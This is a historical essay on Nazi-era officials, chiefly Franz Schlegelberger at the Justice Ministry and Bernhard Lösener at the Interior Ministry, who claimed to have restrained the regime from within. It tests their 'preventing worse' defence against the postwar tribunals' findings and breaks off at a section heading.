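# Officials who served authoritarian regimes and claimed to restrain them from within

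## What the officials claimed, and the states they served

Many people who held office under the dictatorships of the twentieth century said afterwards that they had stayed to limit the damage. The stock German phrase for this defence is *Schlimmeres verhüten* ("preventing worse"). The official concedes that his government was criminal or oppressive, but says that events would have been worse without him. Judges, state secretaries and diplomats of Nazi Germany offered this defence after 1945, as did senior civil servants who had run ministries under German occupation. Economists who worked for Francisco Franco in Spain (1939–1975) and Augusto Pinochet in Chile (1973–1990) made a more hopeful claim, that their reforms would loosen the regime from inside.

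The claim to have restrained a regime from within can be credible. In *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, the legal philosopher David Luban studied two lawyers who kept their posts in the Third Reich and concluded that both saved lives. But the claim is also very convenient for the officials who make it. Germans use the term desk perpetrator (*Schreibtischtäter*) for an official who sets crimes in motion by drafting and signing papers. The official can cite the same papers as evidence of restraint, but as Luban points out, someone who makes an evil policy less bad is still carrying it out.

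### Five premises

Spelled out in the official's own voice, the defence needs five things to be true:

1. The harm was coming whether or not I served.
2. Whoever took over my post would have done more of it.
3. My post gave me room to reduce the harm.
4. I used that room.
5. The good I did outweighed what my service gave the regime.

Evidence for the first premise has to come from outside the official's own office, such as an order older than his draft, a harsher text that a rival agency had ready, or a purge already under way in the streets. An individual official can often show that the premise holds in his case, but a whole profession cannot. Although no single lawyer was indispensable to the anti-Jewish laws, the Nazi leaders could hardly have written and enforced them without any lawyers. The political theorist Hannah Arendt rejected the whole defence largely on that ground.

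The second premise is that a replacement would have been worse. Bernhard Lösener, the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on the persecution of Jews, wrote in 1950 that a zealous Party member in his post would have brought "additional and untold misfortune to countless people". It would help test this to know who chose the successor, who the candidates were and, where the official did leave, what his successor did. Luban asks why Lösener took it for granted that his superior, Wilhelm Stuckart, who partly shared his aims, would have picked a zealot. Lösener also said that his ministry contained quite a few men who fought the Party. This complicates the argument, because the more of them there were, the more likely it is that one of them would have replaced him.

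For the third premise, Luban borrows the German word *Spielraum* (room for manoeuvre) to describe how far an official can object, delay or obstruct before he loses his post, his liberty or his life. The best evidence is what happened to people who tried. Luban finds that Lösener had plenty of room inside the ministry, where his superiors protected him, and very little outside it, because the ministry had no control over the SS, the Party's elite security and military force. An official who pleads that he would have been killed for any objection may excuse himself, but he also gives up the third premise.

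Minutes, drafts and letters from the time are better evidence of whether an official used the freedom he had than memoirs, which officials wrote with a court or their reputation in mind. But an official who obstructed in secret had good reason to leave no written record. Lösener said that he burned correspondence at home, and that he argued against persecution only on practical grounds because anyone who spoke to Hitler of pity had already lost. If that is true, the file of a secret mitigator will look much like that of a willing functionary, and a historian cannot tell them apart by suspicion alone. A historian can still ask what the official did with the rest of his working week. Lösener held his post for about ten years and described a series of bureaucratic battles, but Luban notes that he did not say what he did the rest of the time.

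Assessing the fifth premise requires considering both the good an official did and the harm. The good cannot be measured by how many people a decree exempted on paper, because exemption did not guarantee survival. The harm includes the routine work and skill the official contributed, as well as the reassurance that a respectable official gives colleagues and the public by turning up each morning, which nobody can count. Neither the good nor the harm simply cancels the other. Luban argues that a drafter who wrote both the persecuting clauses and the exemptions caused both.

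The premises are also in tension. The more firmly the regime had decided on a harm, the less anyone could do to reduce it, and an official with a lot of discretion was one who mattered to the regime.

### The state that kept its officials

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Over the next twenty months or so, the Nazis brought the civil service, the professions and associations of every kind, including football clubs and choirs, under Party control. They called this *Gleichschaltung*, meaning "coordination" or "synchronization" (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum [USHMM], *Gleichschaltung*).

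For officials the decisive measure was the civil service law of 7 April 1933. *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service (April 7, 1933)*, the English text in German History in Documents and Images, permits dismissal "even when there are no grounds for such action under existing law". Section 3 retired officials "of non-Aryan descent". Section 4 allowed the government to dismiss anyone whose political past did not guarantee unreserved loyalty to the national state, section 6 allowed it to retire others to simplify administration, and section 7 ruled out any appeal. Hindenburg insisted that the racial clause exempt officials who had been in service since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. The regime withdrew these exemptions after his death in August 1934. Hitler signed the law with his interior minister, Wilhelm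 Frick, and his finance minister, Count Schwerin von Krosigk, a career official who had held the post since before Hitler took power.

The purge was brutal for its victims but removed only a small share of the service. USHMM's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* reports that in the justice administration of Prussia, the largest German state, the government dismissed 420 of 6,560 judges, prosecutors and ministry officials, or about 6 percent, and the rest stayed. The government removed 128 as Jews, 100 as politically unreliable and 192 to save money and simplify the administration. Career officials who later said they had stayed to restrain the regime had usually first watched it expel some of their colleagues.

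Officials did much of their adapting without orders from above, which historians call self-coordination. *‘Self-Coordination’ and Its Origins*, by the historian Darren O’Byrne, traces it through the cabinet minutes of 1933. On 7 March Hitler demanded the execution of Marinus van der Lubbe, the Dutchman accused of burning down the Reichstag, the German parliament. The penalty for arson at the time of the fire was prison, and Franz Schlegelberger, state secretary in the Justice Ministry, objected that nobody may be given a punishment that the law did not provide for when he acted. On 24 March he brought to the cabinet the draft law that made the execution possible. O’Byrne reads the objection as one step in an adjustment between politicians and administrators, not as resistance. The episode does show that in March 1933 a senior official could contradict Hitler in cabinet and keep his job, which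 bears on the third premise, though Schlegelberger then made little use of that freedom.

The case of Johannes Krohn, a senior official in the Labour Ministry, shows how hard it can be to identify a motive. In the spring of 1933 gangs of Storm Troopers, the Party's brown-shirted paramilitaries, were throwing elected members of works councils out of the factories. Krohn drafted a law that reserved such removals to the state authorities, who could expel members for acting in ways hostile to the state, "especially in a communist sense". One could read this as an attempt to stop mob rule, or equally as the same purge carried out through legal procedure. O'Byrne offers a third reading, in which the ministry was defending its territory against Party rivals. All three readings fit the document, but only the first supports the claim that Krohn restrained the regime, and only weakly, since the councillors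 lost their seats either way.

Such rivalry never stopped. Party organisations and special agencies claimed work that belonged to the ministries, and the SS pursued its own racial policy with little regard for either. In 1941 the lawyer Ernst Fraenkel gave the best-known description of this arrangement, calling Nazi Germany a dual state in which a "normative state" of courts and ministries still worked by rules, beside a "prerogative state" of police and Party power that recognised none. After the war, officials used this description to place themselves on the lawful side and the crimes on the other. The historian Alexander Nützenadel recalls in *Bureaucracy, Work and Violence* that Jane Caplan objected in 1978 that ministerial officials had done this to exonerate themselves. She argued that the ministries had come under pressure from the new agencies but had also gained powers.

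The Labour Ministry's record supports her view. By 1939 it had grown to sixteen departments, with authority over wages, housing, social insurance and much else. It removed its Jewish staff and many socialists and trade unionists in 1933, but Party members made up well below 20 percent of its personnel until 1938, when a hard-line Nazi took charge of appointments. An official who resigned before then would quite probably have been replaced by another trained civil servant who did not belong to the Party, so the fear of being replaced by a Party man was much better founded after 1938.

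The Nazi regime despised bureaucrats but kept many of them because, Nützenadel argues, it could not carry out its policies without people who knew how to administer them. USHMM's *The Role of Civil Servants* describes a conservative, nationalist and authoritarian corps that also shared the Nazis' hatred of communism and contempt for the Weimar Republic, the democracy of 1918–1933, and regarded the new government as legitimate. Most civil servants were not radical antisemites, but they drafted the decrees that defined who was a Jew, taxed Jewish property and authorised the state to confiscate the belongings of people it had deported.

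### Inner emigration

The defence became mixed up with a second idea, which began among writers. According to Neil Donahue's *“Coming to Terms” with the German Past*, people began in the early 1930s to use "inner emigrants" as praise for opponents of the Nazis who remained in Germany and turned inward. In 1935 a masked man appeared at a writers' congress in Paris as the emissary of anti-fascist authors still in Germany.

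The quarrel came ten years later, in August 1945, when the novelist Walter von Molo published an open letter asking Thomas Mann, the most famous of the exiled German writers, to come home from America. Another novelist, Frank Thiess, joined in much less courteously. He claimed that writers like himself had gone through an emigration of the spirit and were morally superior to those who had left. The German Exile Archive's *Exile Debates* quotes his charge that the exiles had watched the German tragedy "from the box and rear stall seats of abroad". Mann refused to return, and answered that any book that could get into print in Germany between 1933 and 1945 was "less than worthless". He wrote that a stench of blood clung to all of these books and that they ought to be pulped. Donahue thinks Thiess did lasting damage to his own term, which people have since suspected of being a self-serving excuse.

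Mann's verdict was too sweeping, and later scholars have gone back to judging each author and text separately. But Thiess's position also offered something to people who weren't writers, because it separated conduct from conviction and presented staying as the harder and more responsible choice. Officials spoke in the same way. Lösener wrote that his first superior at the Interior Ministry rejected the persecution of the Jews "deep inside himself". Luban compares Thiess to the Germans who accused returning refugees, including the future chancellor Willy Brandt, of having deserted their country.

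Claiming inner emigration is different from claiming to have prevented worse, though, and officials benefited from conflating the two. An official's private opposition to the regime is not evidence for any of the five premises. At most, it explains why he might have wanted to use his room for manoeuvre.

### The courts

Officials made these claims before several kinds of tribunal, which examined different questions. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, with judges from the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union, tried the main surviving leaders in 1945–46 for crimes against peace, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Under its charter, superior orders were not a defence, but the judges could consider them in sentencing. Frick was among the defendants it sentenced to hang.

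In December 1945 the Allied body that governed occupied Germany issued Control Council Law No. 10, which allowed each occupying power to hold trials in its own zone. American judges conducted the twelve subsequent Nuremberg trials of 1946–49 under this law. The two most relevant to civil servants are the Justice Case, against judges and Justice Ministry officials, and the Ministries Case, against diplomats and senior officials from other departments. Stuckart was a defendant in the Ministries Case. Lösener, his former subordinate, testified for the prosecution, but Luban thinks this testimony may have done more to excuse Stuckart than to convict him. The judges found Stuckart guilty and sentenced him to the three years and ten months he had already spent in custody.

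Denazification panels, first under the Allies and then increasingly under German control, classified people by their part in the regime and could bar them from office. They were not criminal courts, but a former official's career was often at stake. Some officials pleaded that they had prevented worse. Krohn instead wrote to the denazification authorities in January 1947 that the change of government in 1933 had followed the constitution and resembled the many others he had served through, so he had seen no reason to leave. His account is perhaps more believable because it is less flattering than a claim of secret restraint.

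### Four kinds of claimant

Mitigators claim to have softened particular measures, for example by narrowing a definition, delaying a decree or keeping a fanatic out of a post. This claim depends on all five premises. Most of the judges and ministry lawyers belong in this group.

The technician makes a smaller claim. He says that he supplied expertise in engineering, finance or administration, and that how the government used it was a political matter for which he was not responsible. He therefore need not show that he reduced any harm. The difficulty is that the policies depended on such expertise, a problem Nützenadel also raises about the ministries.

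The conspirator uses outward loyalty as cover. He keeps his post because it gives him information, travel papers or access to men who command troops, and he asks to be judged by what he was plotting. Assessing his claim requires knowing when he joined the plot and having independent evidence that he joined at all. Konrad Adenauer, the first West German chancellor, joked that more people seemed to have taken part in the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler than had been living in Germany at the time.

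The reformer, who looks furthest ahead, expects the regime itself to change, usually because prosperity or legal order will make it milder, and sees his service as contributing to that change. His claim can take decades to test. Even if the dictatorship ends, the claim requires evidence that his work helped end it and did not prolong it.

Few of these careers fit a single description. Lösener, who said he had been a moderating influence, sheltered a fugitive from the July plot, and the Gestapo imprisoned him for it. He also claimed to have belonged since 1936 to the resistance circle around the politician Carl Goerdeler, but the major histories of that circle do not mention him.

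## Staying to keep out a worse successor: Franz Schlegelberger at the Justice Ministry

Most officials who said that a worse man would have taken their place could not prove it, but Schlegelberger could point to his successor, Otto Thierack. Schlegelberger became state secretary at the Justice Ministry in October 1931 and served under Franz Gürtner, a conservative nationalist. He objected briefly in the van der Lubbe affair of 1933 but stayed at the ministry for another nine years. When Gürtner died on 29 January 1941, Schlegelberger became acting minister. He ran the ministry until 20 August 1942, when Hitler gave the post to Thierack, a committed Nazi and president of the People's Court, which tried treason cases.

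In the Justice Case of 1947, Schlegelberger argued in his defence that he had stayed to stop Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and the police, from taking criminal justice away from the courts. In an opening statement reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal Volume III*, his counsel claimed that the arrival of Thierack, his eventual successor, had been "already threateningly forecast" and that Schlegelberger had devoted himself entirely to preventing it. Counsel also said that when Schlegelberger retired, the BBC reported that the last judge in Germany had disappeared.

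According to the same speech, Hitler had already entrusted criminal law to Roland Freisler, the ministry's other state secretary, whom counsel called Schlegelberger's "antipode". This is a difficulty for the defence, because a zealot was running the most dangerous part of the ministry while Schlegelberger was supposedly keeping the zealots out.

Schlegelberger also maintained that a state secretary had no right to resign. This was wrong for most of his service, since the civil service law let officials leave at any time until an amendment of March 1939 allowed the government to refuse. It also conflicts with his claim that he stayed to protect others, because it implies that he had no choice. When Thierack took over, Schlegelberger by his own account turned down another high post and insisted on retiring, so he evidently had some choice by then.

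### What he gave up to keep the ministry

In the spring of 1941 Hitler wanted a separate criminal law for Poles, and probably for Jews too, in the parts of Poland that Germany had annexed. On 17 April Schlegelberger sent a draft to Hans Lammers, head of the Reich Chancellery, Hitler's government office. According to Military Tribunal III's *Opinion and Judgment* in the Justice Case, the draft denied Poles and Jews the right to appeal, to challenge a German judge for prejudice and to testify on oath. It also replaced ordinary imprisonment with two grades of prison camp. An official who summarised the draft five days later called it draconic and noted that courts could impose the death penalty throughout.

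The same official found only two points on which Schlegelberger differed from the Party leadership. The Party wanted regional governors to introduce the law, while he wanted a decree for the whole Reich. The Party also wanted flogging, which he refused. The judges gave him some credit for this refusal, one of the few times the papers show him making a measure milder. He can also fairly say that Hitler had decided to discriminate before the drafting began. But the government based its law of 4 December 1941 on his draft, and on 31 January 1942 he extended that law to offences committed before it existed, if the prosecutor agreed. In 1933 he had told the cabinet that the state must not punish people retroactively in this way. In 1942 alone, courts convicted 61,836 people under the law.

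The second large concession concerned prisoners from occupied countries. In December 1941 Hitler issued the Night and Fog decree. If the army could not quickly try and execute someone accused of resistance, it was to take that person secretly to Germany and tell the family nothing. Rudolf Lehmann, head of the armed forces' legal department, testified that military lawyers had objected to the plan as a breach of international law. He then proposed that civilian courts take the cases. Freisler replied that he needed permission from Schlegelberger, in Lehmann's view the only person who could give it.

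Schlegelberger signed the decree of 7 February 1942 that brought the prisoners into his courts. Judges could hear foreign witnesses only if the prosecutor approved, and the decree required them to warn the prosecutor if they meant to depart from the sentence he proposed. Two officials who handled these cases later told the court they had been uneasy. One of them, Wolfgang Mettgenberg, said the ministry should never have accepted the cases.

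It is harder to say what a refusal would have achieved. The planners had also considered giving the prisoners to the Gestapo, the secret police, and a secret trial may have been better than no trial. This is probably the best case for Schlegelberger's signature, but it depends on the courts offering some protection, and he had signed away most of the safeguards that would have made them do so.

His interventions in single cases followed a similar logic. Hitler had been ordering the police to collect people whom courts had merely imprisoned, and to kill them, usually within 24 hours. Gürtner had protested and won only a promise that the ministry would hear of each case. In March 1941 Schlegelberger asked Hitler to tell him which verdicts he disliked, so that the ministry could act. An official might reasonably hope to save some prisoners by keeping their cases inside the courts, since the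 police sometimes killed people precisely because a judge had been lenient. But two of the cases that followed went like this:

- Markus Luftgas, a Jew, was serving two and a half years for hoarding eggs. On 25 October 1941 Lammers wrote that Hitler wanted him sentenced to death. Four days later Schlegelberger replied that he had handed Luftgas to the Gestapo for execution.
- Ewald Schlitt, a building technician, had received a prison term. Hitler telephoned to complain in March 1942. Schlegelberger sent the case to a special panel of the highest court, which imposed the death sentence, and the state executed Schlitt at once.

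Schlitt did get a second hearing, but it made no difference to what happened to him. Luftgas did not even get that.

Schlegelberger also removed judges who displeased Hitler. In the spring of 1941, a court in Lüneburg found extenuating circumstances for a Polish farmhand. The Chancellery complained, and within days Schlegelberger reported that he had replaced the presiding judge and both of his colleagues.

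The case of a policeman named Klinzmann is the most damaging to the claim that Schlegelberger was holding off the police. A farmhand on trial for his life had said that Klinzmann beat a confession out of him, and a judge convicted Klinzmann of brutality. This was the sort of judicial independence Schlegelberger said he was protecting. Himmler objected to the sentence. Schlegelberger cancelled it, had the entry struck from Klinzmann's criminal record and told Lammers he could not understand the verdict. Himmler thanked Schlegelberger and promoted Klinzmann.

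He also lent the regime his standing as a jurist. In April 1941 he chaired a conference of senior judges and prosecutors about the secret killing of disabled people in institutions. Some judges had been trying to find out what had happened to patients under their guardianship, and Gürtner had already removed one of them, Lothar Kreyssig, who refused to accept the killings. Schlegelberger assured the conference that the programme was lawful, which his audience would hardly have accepted from Himmler.

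### Thierack's ministry

Hitler gave Thierack explicit authority to depart from any existing law. On 18 September 1942, less than a month after taking office, Thierack met Himmler and agreed to hand over prisoners "to be worked to death". The agreement covered all Jews, Roma, Russians and Ukrainians in the prisons, everyone held in preventive detention, Poles with sentences of more than three years, and Czechs and Germans with more than eight. They also agreed that ordinary courts would stop trying Jews, Poles and several other groups and leave them to the police.

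Thierack was explicit about the purpose when he wrote in October to Martin Bormann, head of the Party's central office, that the courts could make only a small contribution to exterminating these peoples. Karl Engert, a senior official in Thierack's ministry, later stated under oath that about 12,000 prisoners had been assigned for transfer and that his own division had selected 3,000 of them in 1942. The Catholic chaplain of the prison at Amberg said that batches of prisoners went from there to the Mauthausen concentration camp, and that everyone in the first batch was said to have died.

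Thierack also made the Night and Fog procedure harsher. Under his amended rules the courts had to hand prisoners over to the Gestapo even after acquitting them or after the prisoners had served their sentences. On 9 September 1942 the special courts at Kiel, Essen and Cologne had cases pending against 1,456 people. By November 1943 the authorities had turned over 5,240 accused to these courts. Thierack brought in the People's Court as well, and the official who assigned the cases testified that about half of the prisoners it tried were executed.

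From October 1942 Thierack sent judges confidential letters criticising rulings that he thought too fair to Jews. Schlegelberger had also sent judges instructions, but Thierack made this a regular system. Thierack was worse by any of these measures, and the second premise of the defence, that a replacement would do more harm, holds better for Schlegelberger than for almost anyone else who used that defence.

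### "Much truth", and a life sentence

The judges accepted that Himmler had been attacking the courts, and of Schlegelberger's fear of a worse successor they wrote that "there is much truth in this also". They still convicted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity.

The judges reasoned in part that Schlegelberger had done the killing he claimed to be preventing. Military Tribunal III found that he and his colleagues "took over the dirty work" to keep Hitler's favour, using the courts to persecute Jews and Poles and to terrorise occupied countries. The police later killed far more people, but the tribunal called this "cold comfort" to those who had survived the courts. The judges also thought that using courts for such purposes involved a particular evil that open atrocities do not. This second argument is more open to dispute, since prisoners whom the police shot without trial were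 no better off because the killing was open.

The judges then considered the consequences of his service. If courts could kill thousands, they asked, why should the police not kill tens of thousands? Schlegelberger had "resigned too late", when the damage was already done. Their rhetorical question implied that the killing by the courts had helped lead to the killing by the police. Whether that is right depends on how far Thierack used what Schlegelberger had left him.

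The court also noticed that several defendants claimed both to have stayed to resist Himmler and to have known nothing of what his men were doing. To take credit for keeping the police out, they had to admit that they knew why it mattered, and the judges could not see how both claims could be true.

Schlegelberger's conviction covered less of the harm than a historian's account would. The tribunal based it mainly on racial persecution and the treatment of people from occupied countries. It declined to treat the harsh wartime laws against looting, hoarding, repeat offending or defeatist talk as criminal in themselves, even though German courts sentenced people to death under them.

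The judges called Schlegelberger "a tragic character" who had loathed the evil he did. They may have been generous, since they believed he had resigned because the cruelty had become too much for him, while he himself insisted that Hitler had released him. Hitler gave him a letter of thanks and 100,000 Reichsmarks when he left, and in 1944 granted him special permission to spend the money on a farm.

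Schlegelberger received a life sentence but served only about three years. The American High Commissioner released him on health grounds in 1950. A year later a denazification panel put him in the least culpable category, and he began to draw a full pension. West Germany was then rehiring many of the judges he had once supervised. The state of Schleswig-Holstein stopped the pension in 1959. Schlegelberger argued in court that he had remained in office only to preserve the rule of law as far as he could, breaking some of its principles to prevent worse breaches. Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history-education website, describes his legal fight as successful, although it ended in a compromise with the state. He died in 1970.

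### Calculating the difference

The replacement argument can be written as a sum:

*Gain from staying = S − O − A*

An official's staying prevented worse only if a successor who took over at the start would have done more harm than his staying caused. That includes the harm the official did during that time and any harm that resulted from the capacity and credibility his service added to the regime, even after he left.

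Thierack's 12,000 prisoners can serve as a rough test. Suppose that, if Thierack had become minister in January 1941, he would have handed Himmler as many prisoners in the following nineteen months as he did after August 1942. This is generous to Schlegelberger, because Thierack was in office for longer than that. If we leave out Schlegelberger's own victims for now, O is zero. Then, if Schlegelberger's service added nothing to Thierack's power, he spared 12,000 people by staying.

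But Thierack transferred those 12,000 using the laws, procedures and intimidated judges he had inherited. If some of the transfers were possible only because of what Schlegelberger had done, Thierack would have managed fewer in 1941, so S falls. The extra transfers after 1942 would also count against Schlegelberger's service, so A rises.

| Share of the transfers that depended on Schlegelberger's concessions | S | A | Gain from staying, before his own victims |
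|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| A quarter | 9,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Half | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Three quarters | 3,000 | 9,000 | −6,000 |

The gain disappears at half, or at a third if Thierack would have transferred only half as many people in the shorter period. We still have to add to O Luftgas, Schlitt, the people sentenced under the law for Poles and Jews, and the first Night and Fog prisoners, at least where a successor would have spared them.

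Nobody can measure the true share, but there is evidence on both sides. Schlegelberger's law counts against him because it helped to fill the prisons with the people whom Thierack handed over. If courts convicted people under it at an even rate through 1942, about 39,000 of that year's convictions came before Schlegelberger left. Thierack also inherited the Night and Fog procedure and had only to amend it. In the month he left, Schlegelberger agreed to widen a draft that would take away Jews' right of appeal. After changes under Thierack, that draft became the regulation of July 1943 that left the punishment of Jews to the police.

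In Schlegelberger's favour, the police were taking prisoners before he became acting minister. Hitler had ordered the ministry to put certain detainees at Himmler's disposal in August 1939, and the sweeping powers he gave Thierack in 1942 did not come from anything Schlegelberger had signed. Hitler might well have reached the same arrangement even if the ministry had resisted to the end. A share of a third or a half is therefore plausible but unproven.

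Schlegelberger could not have known these figures in 1941, or how long he would last, but he could have known that each concession made him more like the man he feared. Each one brought O closer to S, while A kept growing. If he had conceded everything that Thierack would have done, O would have equaled S, and his service could only have made things worse.

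## Exempting some victims to save them: Bernhard Lösener and the asylum officials

Schlegelberger's defence depended on what another man would have done in his post, whereas Bernhard Lösener could point to the wording of the laws. He helped to write the persecution of the Jews into German law, and he repeatedly argued for a definition of "Jew" that would cover fewer people. Some doctors and officials who ran German asylums similarly worked on lists of patients whom the regime meant to kill and tried to shorten them.

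Most of what we know about Lösener's aims comes from his own postwar testimony. EHRI's *Lösener, Bernhard*, an archive record, lists interrogations from October 1947 and February 1948, and he wrote his memoir in 1950, two years before he died. A German history journal first printed the memoir in 1961, and an English version followed in Lösener's *Legislating the holocaust* (2001). According to Luban, the memoir appeared when East Germany was publicising the Nazi pasts of West German officials, and the trial in Jerusalem of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised deportations to the death camps, was drawing attention to desk perpetrators whom West Germany had protected. The most prominent target was Hans Globke, the chancellor's chief of staff, who had worked closely with Lösener on Jewish affairs. In Luban's account, Globke's supporters published the memoir to help defend him. They had good reason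 to want a story in which the ministry's lawyers had secretly been on the victims' side, though that does not make the memoir false.

### Drafting the Nuremberg Laws

By Lösener's account, he was out celebrating a promotion on the night of 13 September 1935 when his superior called and told him to fly to Nuremberg in the morning. Hitler wanted to announce major legislation at the Party rally there, and nobody had drafted it. Over the next two days a small team wrote four versions, ranging from severe to mild, and sent them to Hitler. He chose the mildest, for which Lösener took "a certain amount of credit".

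Historians have doubts about this scene. Nobody has found the four drafts, and officials had been preparing such laws for some time. Luban thinks Lösener very probably had the preparatory papers with him on the plane. In June 1934, a commission on criminal law had debated long and fiercely whether to make sex between Jews and other Germans a crime, and Lösener had taken part and opposed the idea. This long preparation makes it easier to believe that the laws would have come without him, but it also means he had more than a year to consider whether he wanted to write them.

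The two Nuremberg Laws banned marriage and sexual relations between Jews and other Germans, and reduced Jews from citizens to nationals. Lösener fought over who counted as a Jew. Under the civil service law of 1933, one Jewish grandparent was enough for an official to lose his job. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and Gerhard Wagner, the leader of the Reich's physicians, wanted to count anyone with a single Jewish great-grandparent. Julius Streicher, an antisemitic agitator, wanted to count anyone with any Jewish ancestry. Lösener tried to confine the laws to "full Jews". The decree of 14 November 1935 that put the laws into effect counted people with at least three Jewish grandparents as Jews, along with people with two who practised the Jewish religion. The regime called others with one or two Jewish grandparents *Mischlinge*, people of mixed descent.

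This is fairly good evidence of restraint, because the final text was narrower than both the rule already in force and the even wider one that powerful men were asking for.

Lösener could win such arguments only by appealing to the regime's own interests. At Nuremberg he warned that a broad definition might turn every German family with a Jewish relative against the government. If he was right, the narrow definition also removed from the persecuted group many of the people whose German relatives were most likely to oppose the government, and left the rest more isolated. Lösener did not consider this harm, though nobody can say how much easier it made the later persecution.

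He also believed that the laws protected the people they still covered. Jews now knew where they stood, he wrote, and had "something to hold on to". A national organisation of German Jews had hoped for much the same in 1935. Luban criticises this belief in a government lawyer, since laws that made racism official were bound to prepare the public for something worse. Lösener also had an early warning that the laws' protections might not hold. He had worked hard to include a paragraph in the November decree annulling private clubs' rules excluding people of Jewish descent, but within weeks Hitler gave a verbal order not to enforce it. Lösener gave no hint of this order in his official commentary on the laws, and when other ministries asked what the paragraph meant, he sent answers that he later called ridiculous.

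### What he believed

Lösener joined the Nazi Party in 1930 and later said he had done so despite its antisemitism. He did not mention in his later accounts that he had joined a splinter Masonic lodge of Christian antisemites in 1920, or that in 1931, as a reserve Storm Trooper, he had given a public speech on "Races and the Jewish Question". He had boasted that the speech persuaded most of an audience of 450 to join the Party. He attributed his appointment as the ministry's specialist on Jews to chance, but the historian Cornelia Essner thinks he got it because of the speech.

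Yet some evidence of his moderation dates from the time. In a pamphlet of 1936 he praised citizenship based on race and complained about past immigration by Jews from eastern Europe, but he also insisted that Nazi doctrine did not assign Germans and Jews different absolute values. He wrote in a legal journal that Hitler wanted the Nuremberg Laws to begin peaceful relations between the two peoples. Hitler had no such aim, and Lösener may have been deceiving himself or trying to nudge other officials towards leniency. Either way, he published this while the Party was saying the opposite. Luban concludes that Lösener accepted racism but rejected persecution, and did not invent this attitude after the war.

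### His figures, and the sterilisation letter

Lösener estimated that the exemption of half-Jews, people with two Jewish grandparents, protected 100,000 people. In 1939 he kept some mixed families out of the buildings and districts where the authorities were concentrating Jews, by arguing that it would be wrong to confine the non-Jewish spouse and the children there. When the regime ordered Jews to wear a yellow star, he won an exception for some of those in mixed marriages. He thought his most important success was persuading Himmler not to deport Jews married to non-Jews, which he believed saved 20,000 lives. He also said that he saw individual Jews at home and at the office and showed them loopholes or, in secret, ways around the law.

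Lösener's concessions became worse. After the mass murder of Jews had begun, he drafted a letter, which Stuckart signed, recommending the sterilisation of all half-Jews. He told the Nuremberg court that the alternative was death, and that the proposal had to appeal to Reinhard Heydrich, Himmler's deputy, who would never have accepted an openly humane one. He said that he and Stuckart had first made sure that mass sterilisation was technically impossible.

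That may be true, and if so the letter was a clever way to gain time. But it put the ministry on record as wanting to sterilise people whom Lösener had spent years trying to exempt. It was also a dangerous bluff, because it depended on nobody acting on it. If the technical obstacle had disappeared, the SS would have had a proposal for mass sterilisation drafted by the official who was supposed to be protecting the victims and signed by his superior.

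### Leaving, slowly

Shortly before Christmas 1941, Lösener learned that Germans had massacred deported German Jews near Riga, in occupied Latvia. He asked for a transfer. Stuckart told him that the killings were happening "on the highest orders". Lösener, by his own account, pointed to his chest and said that a judge in there told him what to do.

Luban notes that Lösener never suggested he felt complicit in the massacre. He worried that people would connect his name with it, because he was well known as the expert on Jewish affairs, and he asked the ministry to publicise his transfer as widely as possible. Stuckart agreed to let him go, but Lösener began his new job only fifteen months later. Until shortly before then, he continued to conduct what he called the most pressing official business of his old post, without saying what that business was.

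Lösener wrote that a civil servant who left the Party would bring catastrophe on himself and his family, but nothing forced him to remain at the Jewish desk. His superior released him from it in the middle of the war, after Lösener had objected to mass murder on grounds of conscience. He could very probably have asked for a transfer sooner.

### Five doubts about the rescue

Luban accepts that Lösener saved lives, but he gives five reasons why staying was less obviously the right choice than Lösener thought.

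The figures count people by legal category. When Lösener left in 1943, the authorities had declared Germany free of Jews. Luban cites an estimate that about 20,000 Jews survived in Germany, some through mixed marriages or mixed descent, but many by hiding. Lösener claimed to have saved that many through the mixed-marriage exemption alone, so the two numbers are hard to reconcile. The figure of 100,000 has a similar weakness, because legal status as a half-Jew did not guarantee safety. Lösener also assumed that he had changed Himmler's mind, though Himmler may have had other reasons and heard from other people.

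Luban also has little doubt that the regime would have turned on the *Mischlinge* if the war had lasted longer or Germany had won. If so, Lösener obtained a delay, and Germany's defeat turned it into a rescue. Many people owe their lives to delay, but nobody drafting a definition in 1935 could have planned on a defeat ten years later. Lösener himself admitted that Himmler and Heydrich ignored the ministry's legal recommendations.

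Luban doubts that a zealot would have replaced Lösener, and his doubt rests largely on Stuckart, whom Lösener described as an ally. Hans-Christian Jasch gives a less reassuring picture of Stuckart in *Definition, Ausgrenzung, Entrechtung und Deportation der Juden*, a chapter on his part in policy towards the Jews. In January 1935 Stuckart, who had lost his post at the education ministry and wanted a new one, wrote to Lammers at the Reich Chancellery denouncing Protestant theologians who had reservations about the oath to Hitler. He followed this with a nineteen-page memorandum and three draft laws to tighten state control of the church. According to Jasch, he saw church policy, like policy towards the Jews, as a chance to prove his loyalty by being especially radical. Hitler received him that month, and Stuckart joined the Interior Ministry in March. He also softened his drafts within weeks,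 apparently because he did not want to isolate himself.

Stuckart might well have appointed a zealot if that had suited him, which strengthens Lösener's argument that his replacement would have been worse. But it weakens Lösener's claim to have had much room for manoeuvre, which depends on Stuckart's protection. If Stuckart was a dependable ally, Lösener had less reason to fear the successor Stuckart would choose.

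Luban also asks about the daily work that Lösener did not describe. Part of the answer is in the catalogue entry for his sworn statement, *Bernhard Lösener*, which says he helped draft 27 anti-Jewish decrees between 1933 and 1943, or about one every four or five months. A fair account of his service would have to examine every clause of those decrees, including the decrees that gave him no opportunity to secure an exemption.

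Luban's remaining doubt is that Lösener reassured his colleagues, who could easily mistake race laws with a scrupulous lawyer's commentary for ordinary laws. Luban thinks the lives saved far outweighed this harm, but Arendt would have given it much more weight.

No court had to resolve these doubts, because Stuckart was on trial at Nuremberg and Lösener appeared only as a witness. The *Judgment*, read out on 11–13 April 1949, includes a section on antisemitism in its findings on Stuckart under war crimes and crimes against humanity. The court convicted him of war crimes, but he had no more time to serve.

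### Names on a list

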